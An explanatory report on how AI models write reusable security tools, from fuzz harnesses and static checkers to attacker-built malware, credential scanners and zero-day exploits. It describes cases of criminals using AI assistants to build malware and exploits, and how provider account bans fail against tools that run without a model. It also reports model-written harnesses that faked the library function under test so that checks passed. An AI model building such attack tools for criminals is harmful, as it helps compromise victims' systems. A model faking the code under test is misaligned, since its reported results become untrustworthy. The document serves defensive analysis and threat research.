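# AI Models That Build Reusable Hacking Tools, and Whether Cyber Evaluations Measure It

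## The difference between attacking a system and building a tool that attacks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, run it, read the results and try again. That makes them useful both for breaking into computer systems and for finding the weak points before an intruder does. A model can help with an intrusion by carrying it out step by step, or by writing a program that does part of the work and can keep doing it after the model has stopped running. The usual tests of hacking ability have the model carry out an intrusion. It is much less clear whether they also measure its ability to write reusable tools.

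### Flaws, exploits and the programs that find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that a hostile party could use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a vulnerability in a web-based administration tool. The developer had written a fixed exception into the login code that let someone with a valid password skip the second login step.

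An exploit is a program or input that makes use of a vulnerability. The criminals' exploit in Google's case was a Python script that skipped the second step. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* adds that an exploit typically carries a payload, the code the attacker wants to run once inside.

People were collecting exploits long before language models existed. An exploit framework is a library of ready-made exploits and the software to launch them. In Metasploit, a framework maintained by the security company Rapid7, users can search for a product by name and find matching exploits, each ranked by how likely it is to disrupt the target, according to Rapid7's *Using Exploits*. Even a single exploit tends to contain reused parts. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, notes that many of the steps in attacking a web browser also work for similar flaws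 in the same browser, so someone who has already built those parts can develop the next exploit faster.

A fuzzer looks for new vulnerabilities by feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watching for failures. The *Fuzzing Handbook* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects, suggests generating random files and opening each one in a web browser. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the target each input reached. They keep the inputs that reached new parts and vary those, so the search gets deeper over time.

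The fuzzing engine is general-purpose, so it needs a fuzz harness to reach a particular function in a particular program. The harness is a short program, often under 100 lines, that passes raw bytes from the engine to the code under test. A harness for an image library can pass the bytes as if they were a picture, but one for a web service must first assemble them into a well-formed request, which takes more code and a better understanding of the target. Compilers such as clang already include an engine, so nearly all the new work goes into the harness. *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) warns that a bad harness can misuse the target and cause spurious crashes that hide the real flaws.

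A static checker searches source code for a pattern of error without running it. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2025) used a language model to write one that warns when code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded.

In a capture-the-flag test, or CTF, the test's creator prepares a system with a deliberate vulnerability and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. The solver proves success by returning the flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example called Dynastic, in which the solver gets an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and must work out how to reverse the encryption.

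To do any of this, a language model needs an agent framework, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a plan so that it can carry out long tasks. The framework lets a model working on Dynastic write a decryption script, run it and read the output, rather than only print the script for a person to try.

### Two runs of the same model

Suppose one model gets two jobs on the same day.

In Dynastic, a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a model is given encryption code that moves each letter along the alphabet by a number of places that depends on the letter's position in the message. The model reads the code, writes a few lines to reverse the shifts, runs them and submits the flag. The run leaves behind a session log, the short script and the flag, a string that gives no access to anything. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how planted false clues affect AI security agents, points out that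 flags are artificial, and CTF authors construct their challenges as puzzles.

The leftover script is typical. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Outside web challenges, the exploitation stage mostly consisted of writing and running a "solve script" like this. So models write code even when the task is to attack a system directly. But each script is written for one challenge, and most CTF evaluations check only whether the flag is correct.

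In the afternoon the same model gets the source code of an image library. It picks a function that reads untrusted files, writes a harness of about eighty lines, compiles it with a standard fuzzing engine and fixes its mistakes until it runs. Then the session ends. An operator copies the finished fuzzer to a few ordinary servers, which have no AI hardware and no connection to any AI company, and runs it for a month. That is about 720 hours, well within the range CNCF gives, which runs from a few minutes to thousands of hours. By default a fuzzer loops forever unless it hits a bug or a timer runs out, and the operator can then restart it.

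The model took no part after the first afternoon, but at the end of the month the operator still has the harness, a collection of inputs that reach deep into the library, and any crashing inputs the fuzzer found. When the library's developers release a new version, the operator can rebuild the fuzzer against it and run it again without the model.

The afternoon's fuzzer finds crashes that might be exploitable, but it leaves the attack to a person or another model. Many crashes are of no use to an attacker. Bazalii and Fleischer describe how crashes have to be sorted after a fuzzing campaign, because a crash may surface far from the flaw that caused it and one flaw can produce several crashes that look different. The morning's run was trivial, but it exploited the flaw and obtained the secret.

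The build phase is when a model writes a tool, and the run phase is when someone later uses it. This division also predates language models. In the human workflow that Bazalii and Fleischer describe, an analyst chooses the targets, writes the harnesses and sorts the crashes by hand, and typically only the fuzzing campaign in the middle is automated. A model that writes harnesses takes over some of the analyst's work, while the run phase still happens on servers as before.

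The static checker shows the same division. Yang and colleagues describe writing a checker as mostly a one-time effort, after which scanning takes ordinary processor time. The kernel function in their example appears more than 7,000 times across some 5,400 files. A checker can scan them all after every kernel change, whereas a model doing the job directly would have to reread them each time, at a cost the researchers call prohibitive.

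However, the build phase can involve running the tool extensively. KNighter runs each new checker on the whole codebase, uses a model to pick out the false alarms, and revises the checker in response. So the build phase ends when the model stops changing the tool, which may be well after the tool first runs.

### Three degrees of dependence

What has to be present in the run phase for the activity to continue? The answer gives three degrees of dependence on AI.

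In a direct attack, the model acts on the target step by step, so the attack stops when the model stops, whether because the job is done, the money has run out or the provider has closed the account. The Dynastic run was a direct attack on a toy.

An any-model pipeline is software that calls an AI model while it runs and lets the operator swap in any model that is good enough. D-CIPHER, the agent framework in the study by Milner and colleagues, is an example. A planner hands out tasks to sub-agents, and the researchers ran the same arrangement with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers.

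A model-free tool is software that a model wrote or helped write and that runs without a model. The month-long fuzzer and the finished kernel checker are examples.

When a model solves a CTF inside D-CIPHER, it is attacking the target directly, even though D-CIPHER is software that would work with any model. The model did not write D-CIPHER, and the attack stops when the model stops. A model that wrote a system like D-CIPHER for someone else to use would be building an any-model pipeline. Judging what a model has built therefore depends on what it leaves behind, not on the software it was working with.

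### Doubtful cases

Real software does not always fit neatly into one of these categories. A workable test is to ask what would still work, and on which targets, if the operator lost access to the model. Most of the doubtful cases come from confusing how much the software depends on the model with how many targets it can reach.

An exploit script that works on only one version of one product is still a model-free tool, because it can be run again without a model. The version limit only narrows its reach. People who collect exploits already treat such scripts as tools. Metasploit, for example, has a "Normal" ranking for exploits that are otherwise reliable but depend on a specific version that is not the common one.

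Google's login script belongs here too. It works on only one product and requires a valid password, but the criminals planned to use it for mass exploitation because a popular product has many installations. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the script, based on the code's many tutorial-style comments, textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini. Once written, the script no longer needed a model.

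A script written to solve a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge also runs without a model. But it is useful only against that challenge, so it makes more sense to count it as a by-product of a direct attack than as a tool.

PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, is harder to classify. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. Its operators can replace the API keys, the credentials software uses to call a company's model, without reinstalling the malware, so it can survive the closing of one account. As Google describes it, though, PROMPTSPY calls only Gemini, even with new keys, so calling it an "any-model" pipeline would overstate its flexibility.

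Some set-ups contain more than one degree of dependence on a model. A static checker is model-free, but it becomes part of a pipeline when a model sorts its warnings. An operator who loses access to the model can still run the checker, but will have more false alarms to sort through.

### Why the difference matters

An operator can pass a tool on to other people, but a direct attack leaves nothing comparable to share. The operator can copy a model-free tool to people who never had access to the model that wrote it, and who perhaps could not have got access. The operator can also share an any-model pipeline, though its new owner has to find a model for it.

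A tool that runs without a model also keeps working when access to the model is lost. Malware that calls a model usually carries API keys and written instructions for the model, and Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that such malware is fragile because a provider can revoke the keys. According to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, the security company's researchers searched a year of samples on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, for these keys and instructions. They found over 7,000 files with more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, the Security Affairs article reports, but the search also turned up MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this type.

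A model's provider can therefore monitor a tool that runs without the model only while someone is using the model to build it. Google says it limits abuse of Gemini by disabling malicious accounts. Disabling an account can interrupt a direct attack in progress, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a fuzzer they have already downloaded.

An operator who keeps the tool but stops using the model also loses some capabilities. An exploit stops working on any target whose owner installs the fix, and it cannot rewrite itself. Fuzzers and static checkers look for crashes and known patterns, but Google's analysts say the login flaw was a logic error, which looks correct to traditional scanners and which the best models are increasingly good at spotting. Whether the gains outweigh these losses depends largely on costs and the number of targets.

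In the build phase, the provider often sees ordinary defensive work, because most of these tools are ordinary defensive software. Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects by May 2025. NIST (2021) recommends static code scanning as one technique for checking software. CSET points out that even exploits have a defensive use, because they help show whether a fix worked. One reason to fuzz one's own code, according to the CNCF handbook for developers, is that attackers will do it otherwise. A fuzzing harness for an image library can be the same eighty lines whether its owner means to report the crashes or exploit them, and a provider that looks only at the code cannot tell which.

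## Fuzzers and code checkers written by AI models

In August 2023, the team behind Google's OSS-Fuzz announced that it was using language models to write fuzz harnesses. The service already had fuzzing engines and servers to run them on, but manual work often kept maintainers from fuzzing their projects effectively, as Google explained when it released its harness-generation framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source in 2024. The framework has since become a common baseline, including in three harness studies from 2026.

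### From a function to a running fuzzer

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides a developer's work into five steps, which begin after someone has chosen what to test. The developer drafts a harness, fixes it until it compiles, runs it briefly to catch its obvious mistakes, runs it for much longer and sorts the crashes, and repairs the vulnerabilities. A model did the first two steps in 2023 and could do the first four by November 2024.

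A large library can have thousands of functions, and many are poor targets. Orion, the system that Bazalii and Fleischer built at NVIDIA, ranks functions by seven measures. Ordinary software computes four of them, including a function's length and the number of other functions it can reach. A language model judges the other three, such as whether the function parses structured input, and then merges all seven into one ranking. On their benchmark, the four computed measures were always right, while the model's search for dangerous expressions was right about 77% of the time.

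QuartetFuzz takes a different route. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, have a model propose whole features to test, such as reading a PNG image, and then rank them with a formula:

danger(f) = sum of unsafe(g) / d(f, g)

The sum covers every function g that f can reach within 20 calls. The term unsafe(g) counts the pointer and memory operations in g, and d(f, g) is the number of calls it takes to get from f to g. Six memory operations add 3 to the score if they are two calls away, but only 0.5 if they are twelve calls away. This weighting favours code that a fuzzer can reach without example inputs to start from. It seems to work. On five projects where the top five candidates had produced bugs, the researchers also fuzzed the candidates ranked sixth to tenth and found no new memory-safety crashes.

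How well a model drafts a fuzzing harness depends a lot on what it gets to read. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *KNighter* group) tested four models on 85 functions from 29 open-source C projects. Given only a task description and the function's declaration, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a valid harness for 50 of the functions within three attempts. Adding header files and examples of other code calling the function raised that to 64. The examples helped most, because they show how to prepare the arguments and in what order to make the calls.

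The draft then goes to the compiler, and any error messages go back to the model so it can fix the draft. Some errors aren't caused by the draft, though. A project's build script is set up for its existing harnesses, so a sound new harness may fail because the script doesn't look in the right folder. In Yang and colleagues' harness study, the system temporarily replaces an existing harness with the new one. If the build still fails, it tries other places before sending certain errors to the model, which might otherwise keep rewriting code that was fine.

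A harness that compiles can still crash immediately because of a bug in the harness itself. In one of Google's examples, the harness tried to open a stored value in an SQLite database before any table existed. The model worked out the problem from the crash and added code to create the table.

QuartetFuzz next checks coverage, the share of the target's code that the generated inputs reach. It runs each harness for ten minutes and measures how many lines and branches (the alternative paths at a decision in the code) the inputs reach. A harness whose inputs reach none cannot pass.

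An engine such as libFuzzer or AFL++ then does the long fuzzing run without the model. Developers usually compile in a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program with a diagnostic message when a memory error occurs. They can use the model again later to sort crashes. In Google's example, the model correctly attributed a memory error in the compression library snappy to the harness, which had released a buffer that the library still needed.

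### What OSS-Fuzz-Gen found

By early 2024 Google had tried the framework on more than 300 C and C++ projects. It had raised line coverage in 160 of them, by up to 29%, and found two new vulnerabilities, in the libraries cJSON and libplist. By November it had raised coverage in 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and Google thinks it had probably been there for two decades. The framework's page now lists 30 bugs.

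These results are unusually useful for separating the model's contribution from the fuzzing engine's. The affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The harnesses were new, so the extra bugs should be credited to the harnesses and whatever wrote them.

It's harder to say how much of that credit is due to the model's skill, because there is no comparison with people writing the same number of new harnesses for the same projects. In cJSON, the model's harness found a new bug in a function for which a person had already written a harness. The model may have had a better idea, or any second harness might have found the bug, because a different harness sets different options and reaches different states. Google recommends writing new kinds of harness for code that already has one, and cites earlier human work that showed the benefit of doing so.

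The coverage figures also need careful interpretation. Google's largest gain was from 77 lines to 5,434, which it reports as a 7,000% increase. According to the table on Google's page for the framework, the project was onednn, and the existing harnesses had compiled in only 210 lines of its code. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how little of the project anyone had been fuzzing. Google warns on the same page that new harnesses may bring in additional code and inflate the gains.

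### Programs that write the inputs

A harness passes inputs to the target program, but it doesn't necessarily produce good ones. This is a problem when the target requires structured input. A C compiler, for example, rejects random characters at its first check, so the fuzzer never reaches the code that runs after it. One remedy is a generator, a program that produces inputs the target will accept. People have written generators by hand, but this takes a lot of work. CSmith, a well-known generator of C programs, has 80,000 lines of code.

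Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025), in *ELFuzz*, have a model write such generators through a kind of breeding. The process starts with a Python program that emits purely random text. In each round the model makes variants of the current programs, in one of three ways:

- it joins the first part of one program to the last part of another, writing the code in between
- it cuts a program off at a random point and writes a new ending
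- it removes some lines from the middle and fills the gap

ELFuzz runs the variants against the target, discards those that are broken or worse than their parents, and keeps those that together cover the most code.

ELFuzz counts one generator as stronger than another only if it reaches every line of the target that the other reaches and at least one more. In the paper's toy example, one generator emits only left brackets and covers 6 lines, while another emits right brackets and asterisks and covers 11. Each reaches code that the other misses, so neither is stronger and both are worth keeping, whereas a simple line count would discard the first.

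On seven benchmarks, ELFuzz reached up to 434.8% more code than the next-best method, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction gives 418.5%). It also triggered up to 216.7% more of the bugs the researchers had planted than the next-best method did. Planted bugs are easy to count but may not resemble natural ones, so the more persuasive test is a 14-day run on the current version of cvc5, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. In that run, ELFuzz found five previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable.

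Chen and colleagues switched off parts of the system one at a time and found that the selection rule contributed most, up to 62.5% of the effectiveness. The model supplies plausible edits, and they think working in small steps reduces the need for a very large model. They call the finished generators "fuzzers", which slightly overstates what the generators do, because they only produce starting inputs. An ordinary fuzzer such as AFL++ must then vary those inputs to reach deeper into the program being tested.

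G2Fuzz applies the idea to inputs that aren't text. Its model writes generators when fuzzing starts and again whenever the fuzzer stops making progress, so it normally still needs a model during the run phase. In one set of experiments, on 11 programs, the model wrote generators only at the start and wasn't needed afterwards. Model fees are low in either version. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) puts them at under $0.20 for a day of fuzzing with GPT-3.5 and under $13 with GPT-4. It also reports that approaches using a language model alone struggle, which is evidence that the conventional fuzzer contributes substantially to G2Fuzz's results.

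A third possible product is a whole fuzzer with its own engine, but none of the systems here has a model write one. They use engines that people built and refined over years to handle mutation, coverage tracking and bookkeeping, and a model has little reason to rewrite what anyone can download. As a result, "AI-written fuzzer" nearly always refers to a harness or generator attached to an existing engine.

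### The harness studies of 2025 and 2026

Orion, from 2025, tries to automate everything around the fuzzing engine, from choosing targets to proposing repairs. Bazalii and Fleischer ran it with GPT-4.1 on two open-source libraries and an NVIDIA device driver. They report that harness writing takes a person about two weeks and Orion 49 minutes, a speedup of 204 times. The human figure comes from internal data on comparable tasks, not a side-by-side trial. Fuzzing the top 12 candidate functions in the open-source libraries for up to 24 hours each exposed two previously unknown vulnerabilities, both in clib.

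The NVIDIA driver was much harder. Every harness for the two public libraries passed Orion's compile-and-review check, but only 42% of those for the driver did. Orion often assumed the wrong header files and misread the compiler's messages. This is only one proprietary driver, but almost all the other results in this field come from well-known open-source code that may have been in a model's training data, so they may not hold for private software.

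The 2026 studies mostly examine why generated harnesses fail. Yang and colleagues found that when a model could not find the right function to call, it sometimes wrote its own function with the same name and called that instead. The harness compiled, ran without crashing and increased coverage, but never tested the real library. Under the barest conditions, 24 of the 61 harnesses by DeepSeek V3.2 that passed the usual checks contained such a fake, as did 10 of the 56 by GPT-5 mini. A simple scan for duplicate names catches these fakes. With the scan in place, GPT-5 mini produced 49 genuine harnesses instead of 46, because it had to keep trying after a fake was rejected.

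The researchers then built HarnessAgent, which adds this scan, better handling of build errors, and tools that let the model look up definitions and examples. They tested it with GPT-5 mini on one function from each of 243 projects. Within three attempts, it produced a valid harness for 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions. Given only error messages, the same model managed 60% and 55%, about the same as OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 55% and 54%. Google's hand-designed context therefore gave this newer model no measurable benefit, whereas letting it look things up helped a lot.

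Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, attribute weak harnesses to the choice of functions. In their example, a proper harness for j40, a library for JPEG XL images, has to make seven calls in order: load the image, set the output format, move to a frame, fetch it, get its pixels, read a row and free the memory. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harness called two unrelated functions. CKGFuzzer's loaded the image and moved to the next frame but never read any pixels. PromeFuzz's also wrote each input to a file on disk, which slows fuzzing badly.

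SynapseFlow traces which data structures each function takes and returns, and uses those links to group related functions. The model then writes the harness in four stages, returning to an earlier stage when something goes wrong. On 25 C projects, SynapseFlow reached 3.07 times the branch coverage of OSS-Fuzz-Gen, 1.71 times that of CKGFuzzer and 4.26 times that of PromeFuzz. It also found seven previously unreported bugs.

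To check that a harness is correct before fuzzing starts, QuartetFuzz has an agent reread the harness it wrote, identify which of the library's rules it may break, and write inputs meant to expose the error. Sheng and colleagues compared the results with 100 harnesses that people had written for OSS-Fuzz. QuartetFuzz produced a working harness in 96 cases, PromeFuzz in 74 and OSS-Fuzz-Gen in 64, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. QuartetFuzz's harnesses and the human-written ones both covered 17.7% of lines on average. The researchers hid the human-written harness from the agent each time, but the model may have seen it in training.

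This comparison contradicts the previous one on a small but telling point. Sheng and colleagues have PromeFuzz ahead of OSS-Fuzz-Gen on branch coverage, 13.4% to 9.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments OSS-Fuzz-Gen comes out ahead of PromeFuzz. The studies used different projects and adapted the rival systems in different ways, and each found its own system to be best. A large multiple over a baseline is therefore weaker evidence than the comparisons inside a single study, where the researchers change one thing at a time:

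| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Valid or working harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, C functions | from error messages alone to the full set of tools | 60% to 88% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | from a written checklist and build-repair loop to the full pipeline | 79 to 96 out of 100 |
| Sheng and colleagues | the QuartetFuzz pipeline | from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash | 96 to 89 out of 100 |

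The software around the model made more difference here than the choice of model. In the checklist test, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the smaller Sonnet, with 76 working harnesses against 79. But both models are capable, so the comparison doesn't show how a much weaker model would do in the same pipeline. None of these tests removes the engine, because without it there would be nothing to measure. The contributions of model, pipeline and engine can't be expressed as shares of a total, because each is useless without the others.

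One can measure a model's gain over a person using the same engine. In the comparison with human harnesses, the model's harnesses achieved no more coverage, but they saved labour. QuartetFuzz's harnesses cost $1.65 each in model fees. The saving matters because Google set out to solve a shortage of people willing to write harnesses.

### Checkers made from old bug fixes

*KNighter* builds static checkers from bug fixes that Linux developers have already made. A model compares the code before and after each fix, describes the underlying mistake and writes a checker that looks for it.

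The checker must then pass validation by giving a warning on the old version and none on the repaired one. If it fails, the model tries again. Only a checker that passes goes on to the rounds of kernel scanning and revision described earlier.

The before-and-after test is a more direct measure than coverage, which shows only that a harness reached some code. But a checker could pass the test by recognising an accidental detail of the one example, such as a function's name, and then find nothing elsewhere. Scanning the kernel exposes checkers that warn too often but does much less to expose those that warn too rarely, because nobody knows how many bugs of the kind they look for remain.

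These results depend on three contributions. The analyser, which people wrote, follows the possible paths through the code. The developers who made the original fix identified a mistake worth looking for. The model turns their single example into a general rule, which used to require someone who knew both the kernel and the analyser. The model's contribution is real, but it leads to variants of known bugs rather than new kinds.

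The same division would apply to a model that wrote queries for CodeQL, an analysis engine that lets people search code roughly as they would search a database. The query would be a reusable tool that runs without the model, and CodeQL would do the analysis. CKGFuzzer, one of the harness systems above, instead uses CodeQL to help build a map of the code, which the model consults when writing a harness.

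### Where these tools fail

The most common failure is a harness that misuses the library. It might call functions in the wrong order, free memory that the library still owns, or pass a buffer with the wrong size. The resulting crash looks like a vulnerability. According to Sheng and colleagues, misuse accounted for 84.4% of the 199 crashes that CKGFuzzer produced. Only 2.7% of PromeFuzz's crashes were real bugs, but the share rose to 89.7% after its designers added a model to filter the crashes.

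Yang and colleagues used HarnessAgent to generate about 1,850 working harnesses for 11 libraries, then fuzzed each harness for an hour. They found 15 real bugs in seven of the libraries, or about one for every 120 harnesses, along with 43 false crashes. The network library libpcap accounted for nine of the false crashes and none of the bugs. Some of the false crashes happen because harnesses target internal functions, which rely on the rest of the library to check and prepare everything first.

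QuartetFuzz did considerably better, but only after extensive filtering. Its harnesses caused 81 crashes across 23 projects, and the system attributed 44 of them to its own mistakes. The other 37, plus five found later, went to the projects' maintainers, who confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. Sheng and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 4.8% (two of 42), but that includes 11 reports still awaiting an answer. Among the 31 with a verdict, the rate was 6.5%.

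False alarms also make maintainers less willing to cooperate. When the same researchers asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to work with them, 58% never replied and 10% refused. Among those who replied, the main concern was that earlier automated tools had flooded them with convincing reports of bugs that didn't exist.

Experienced developers also write faulty harnesses. Sheng and colleagues checked 586 developer-written harnesses that OSS-Fuzz had been running for years and found mistakes in 53 of them. One OpenSSL harness made its calls in the wrong order, and correcting it exposed a memory error that had been in the library for more than 25 years. So a faulty harness can miss real bugs, which then produce no crash report, as well as report false ones.

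Another problem is shallow coverage. In ten-minute runs with no example inputs, the 17.7% of lines that both people and QuartetFuzz reached left most of the code untested. A fuzzer run this way is unlikely to produce a valid image or web request. On four projects, the researchers gave better starting inputs to 14 fuzzers that had found nothing, and the fuzzers then found five more bugs. One in eight of HarnessAgent's harnesses did not reach the function it was meant to test. Google also points out that reaching a line does not prove it free of bugs, because the same line may behave differently under other settings.

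The last limitation is that the fuzzing engine detects only crashes, hangs and whatever its sanitizers can catch, which a better harness alone won't change. Of the 30 bugs on Google's list for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, 28 are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. QuartetFuzz builds in this bias by targeting only functions that can lead to a risky memory operation.

Flaws in a program's logic, such as the skippable login step that Google's threat analysts described, often don't cause a crash. A static checker might catch such a flaw if developers had fixed a similar one before and the pattern was recognisable in the code. A fuzzing harness could also catch it if it included a test that no one can log in without completing both steps. But the person or model writing the harness would have to work out that rule without help from the fuzzing engine.

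## Attack tools that real attackers wrote with AI

Most of the attackers known to have built software with AI wanted programs that control hacked machines, collect passwords or map a victim's network, rather than tools that find flaws, such as fuzzers and static checkers. The best-documented cases date from August 2025 to September 2026, and in most of them the finished program seems to run without an AI model.

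### A malware framework in a week

VoidLink is Linux malware designed mainly for the cloud. Its core is an implant, a program that runs on a victim's machine and receives commands from the attacker's server. It comes with rootkits, which hide malware deep in the operating system, and modules for exploring cloud systems. The security company Check Point found the first samples in December 2025. Check Point Research's first report, *VoidLink*, credited the samples to developers with a strong command of several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems.

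Check Point Research soon changed its view of who had written the framework. Its follow-up, also titled *VoidLink* (2026), concludes that an AI model wrote almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person. That person had left files in an open directory on a server, including source code, planning documents and notes that TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI assistant, saves automatically.

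According to these files, the developer started by giving the assistant a design document and a small existing codebase and asking for a plan, rather than asking for malware. The assistant drew up a schedule for three fictional programming teams, with coding rules and a list of deliverables for each stage. The developer then apparently had the assistant build the framework one stage at a time, with tests to pass before moving on.

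The earliest planning document is dated November 27, 2025, and the plan allowed 30 weeks. A test report dated December 4, a week later, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. One person writing it by hand would have had to produce over 12,000 lines a day, so the dates are better evidence of AI authorship than anything in the code.

The week doesn't include the work on the design document and the small codebase, which already existed, though Check Point believes the model later rewrote all of that code. VoidLink also wasn't finished on December 4, and Check Point watched it gain components and servers afterwards.

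As a test, the analysts gave the recovered plans to a model in the same programming environment, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This shows that a model can do nearly all of the coding from a plan this detailed. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the original, since a human programmer following the same plan would also produce similar code. The test did not cover design, because the analysts already had the plans, and they note that the developer still has to test and integrate the code and refine the specifications.

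From Check Point's description, the implant does not appear to need a model once it is running. The follow-up report names no victims, so VoidLink is better evidence of what one person can build than of what such a tool has done.

### Rougher tools that worked anyway

The attacker in Amazon's FortiGate case had much less skill. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and did not need a flaw in the firewalls.

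Once inside a victim's network, the attacker then used a custom reconnaissance tool. It read the list of connected networks, sorted them by size, ran two scanners (gogo and Nuclei) and produced a ranked list of targets. Both scanners are open-source programs written by others, so the AI-written code had much the same role as a fuzz harness, which connects an existing engine to a new target.

Amazon does not report how long the tool took to write. It found versions in two programming languages, along with scripts for decoding stolen firewall settings, extracting passwords and displaying results. Amazon would normally have taken that much custom software as a sign of a well-resourced development team.

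The code was poor, though. It failed on unusual inputs or conditions. For example, it extracted values from structured data by searching for matching text, which a harmless change in layout can break. The author had also put more effort into formatting the output than into what the tool could do.

The attacker still got into several organisations' Active Directory systems, which manage accounts and passwords on a Windows network, and targeted their backups, a common step before ransomware. But the attacker's notes record repeated failures wherever the owners had patched their software or closed the relevant ports. The attacker usually then moved on to an easier victim.

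Another fairly simple tool, auto_scan, looked for files that people had exposed on the internet by mistake, downloaded them, searched them for passwords and access keys, and tried each one on the service it belonged to. An operation known as Zerofot built it with the coding agents OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes the tool, based on research that Gambit Security published in August 2026.

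Between April 5 and May 23, 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 validated credentials from 1,742 hosts. The credentials included keys for Amazon's cloud and for the AI services of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because auto_scan tests the credentials it finds, the total is a fairly good measure of success, and a better one than the number of files downloaded. None of the steps described requires an AI model.

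RAGE, a third attacker's framework in the same research, breaks into exposed servers and installs software that mines cryptocurrency. Gambit thinks AI generated RAGE and many of the scripts found with it. RAGE also calls a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek while it runs, for advice on managing the hacked machines. Without access to that model, the operator would lose the advice, but the scanning and mining parts should still work.

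### Exploits for flaws nobody had reported

The login script described earlier exploited a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the script the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believes AI helped to develop. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the planned mass attack. The script has no confirmed victims.

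Google is highly confident about AI's role in both finding the flaw and writing the exploit, but the evidence is better for the writing. The clues in the script's style don't show who found the flaw. For the discovery, Google points out that models are good at noticing logic errors like this one, but a person could also have noticed it while reading the code and then asked a model for a script.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used the company's own models, so the company did not have to guess from the code's style whether AI had written it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

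Another group in the report ran an ongoing operation to write exploits. Its members spoke Chinese, and at least two were undergraduates. They set up workflows in which Claude examined the software inside network security appliances, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies. The group kept the exploits that worked in a private collection. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not report how many were real, but the group confirmed in its own lab that a security product had several previously unknown flaws. It also tried to break into government organisations that used the same kinds of appliance it was studying.

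This is the closest criminal or espionage counterpart to AI-assisted fuzzing. The model works more or less continuously during the build phase, so banning the accounts, as Anthropic did, stops the production of new exploits, but attackers can still use the ones they already have.

### Ransomware for people who didn't build it

One example of misuse in Anthropic's August 2025 report is a "no-code malware development campaign" (Anthropic, 2025). A developer who depended on AI sold other criminals kits for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. "No-code" here means that the developer described what the software should do and left the programming to Claude.

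A buyer of a finished kit doesn't need an account with an AI company or to understand how the encryption works. A ban on the seller's account could still affect buyers, because the seller might then struggle to repair or update the kit.

### How much the builder's skill matters

Comparing VoidLink with the FortiGate tool suggests that a skilled builder gets much better software out of AI. Check Point was struck by VoidLink's maturity and efficient design. Amazon rated the FortiGate attacker's skill as low to medium and attributed the tool's failures to AI-generated code that the attacker hadn't refined much.

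The two developers also worked differently. VoidLink's developer began with a specification, imposed coding rules and had working code at the end of each stage to return to if the model later broke something. It takes skill to know that a project needs all this and to judge whether the result is any good. Amazon found that the attacker it studied could not compile custom exploits or fix failed ones, and struggled to adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan.

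This comparison covers only two cases, assessed by two companies with no common standard for code quality. The tools also had different purposes. A reconnaissance script can skip inputs it fails to read, but a rootkit that fails can crash the machine it is hiding on. The FortiGate attacker may have had little reason to polish a tool that was good enough for easy victims.

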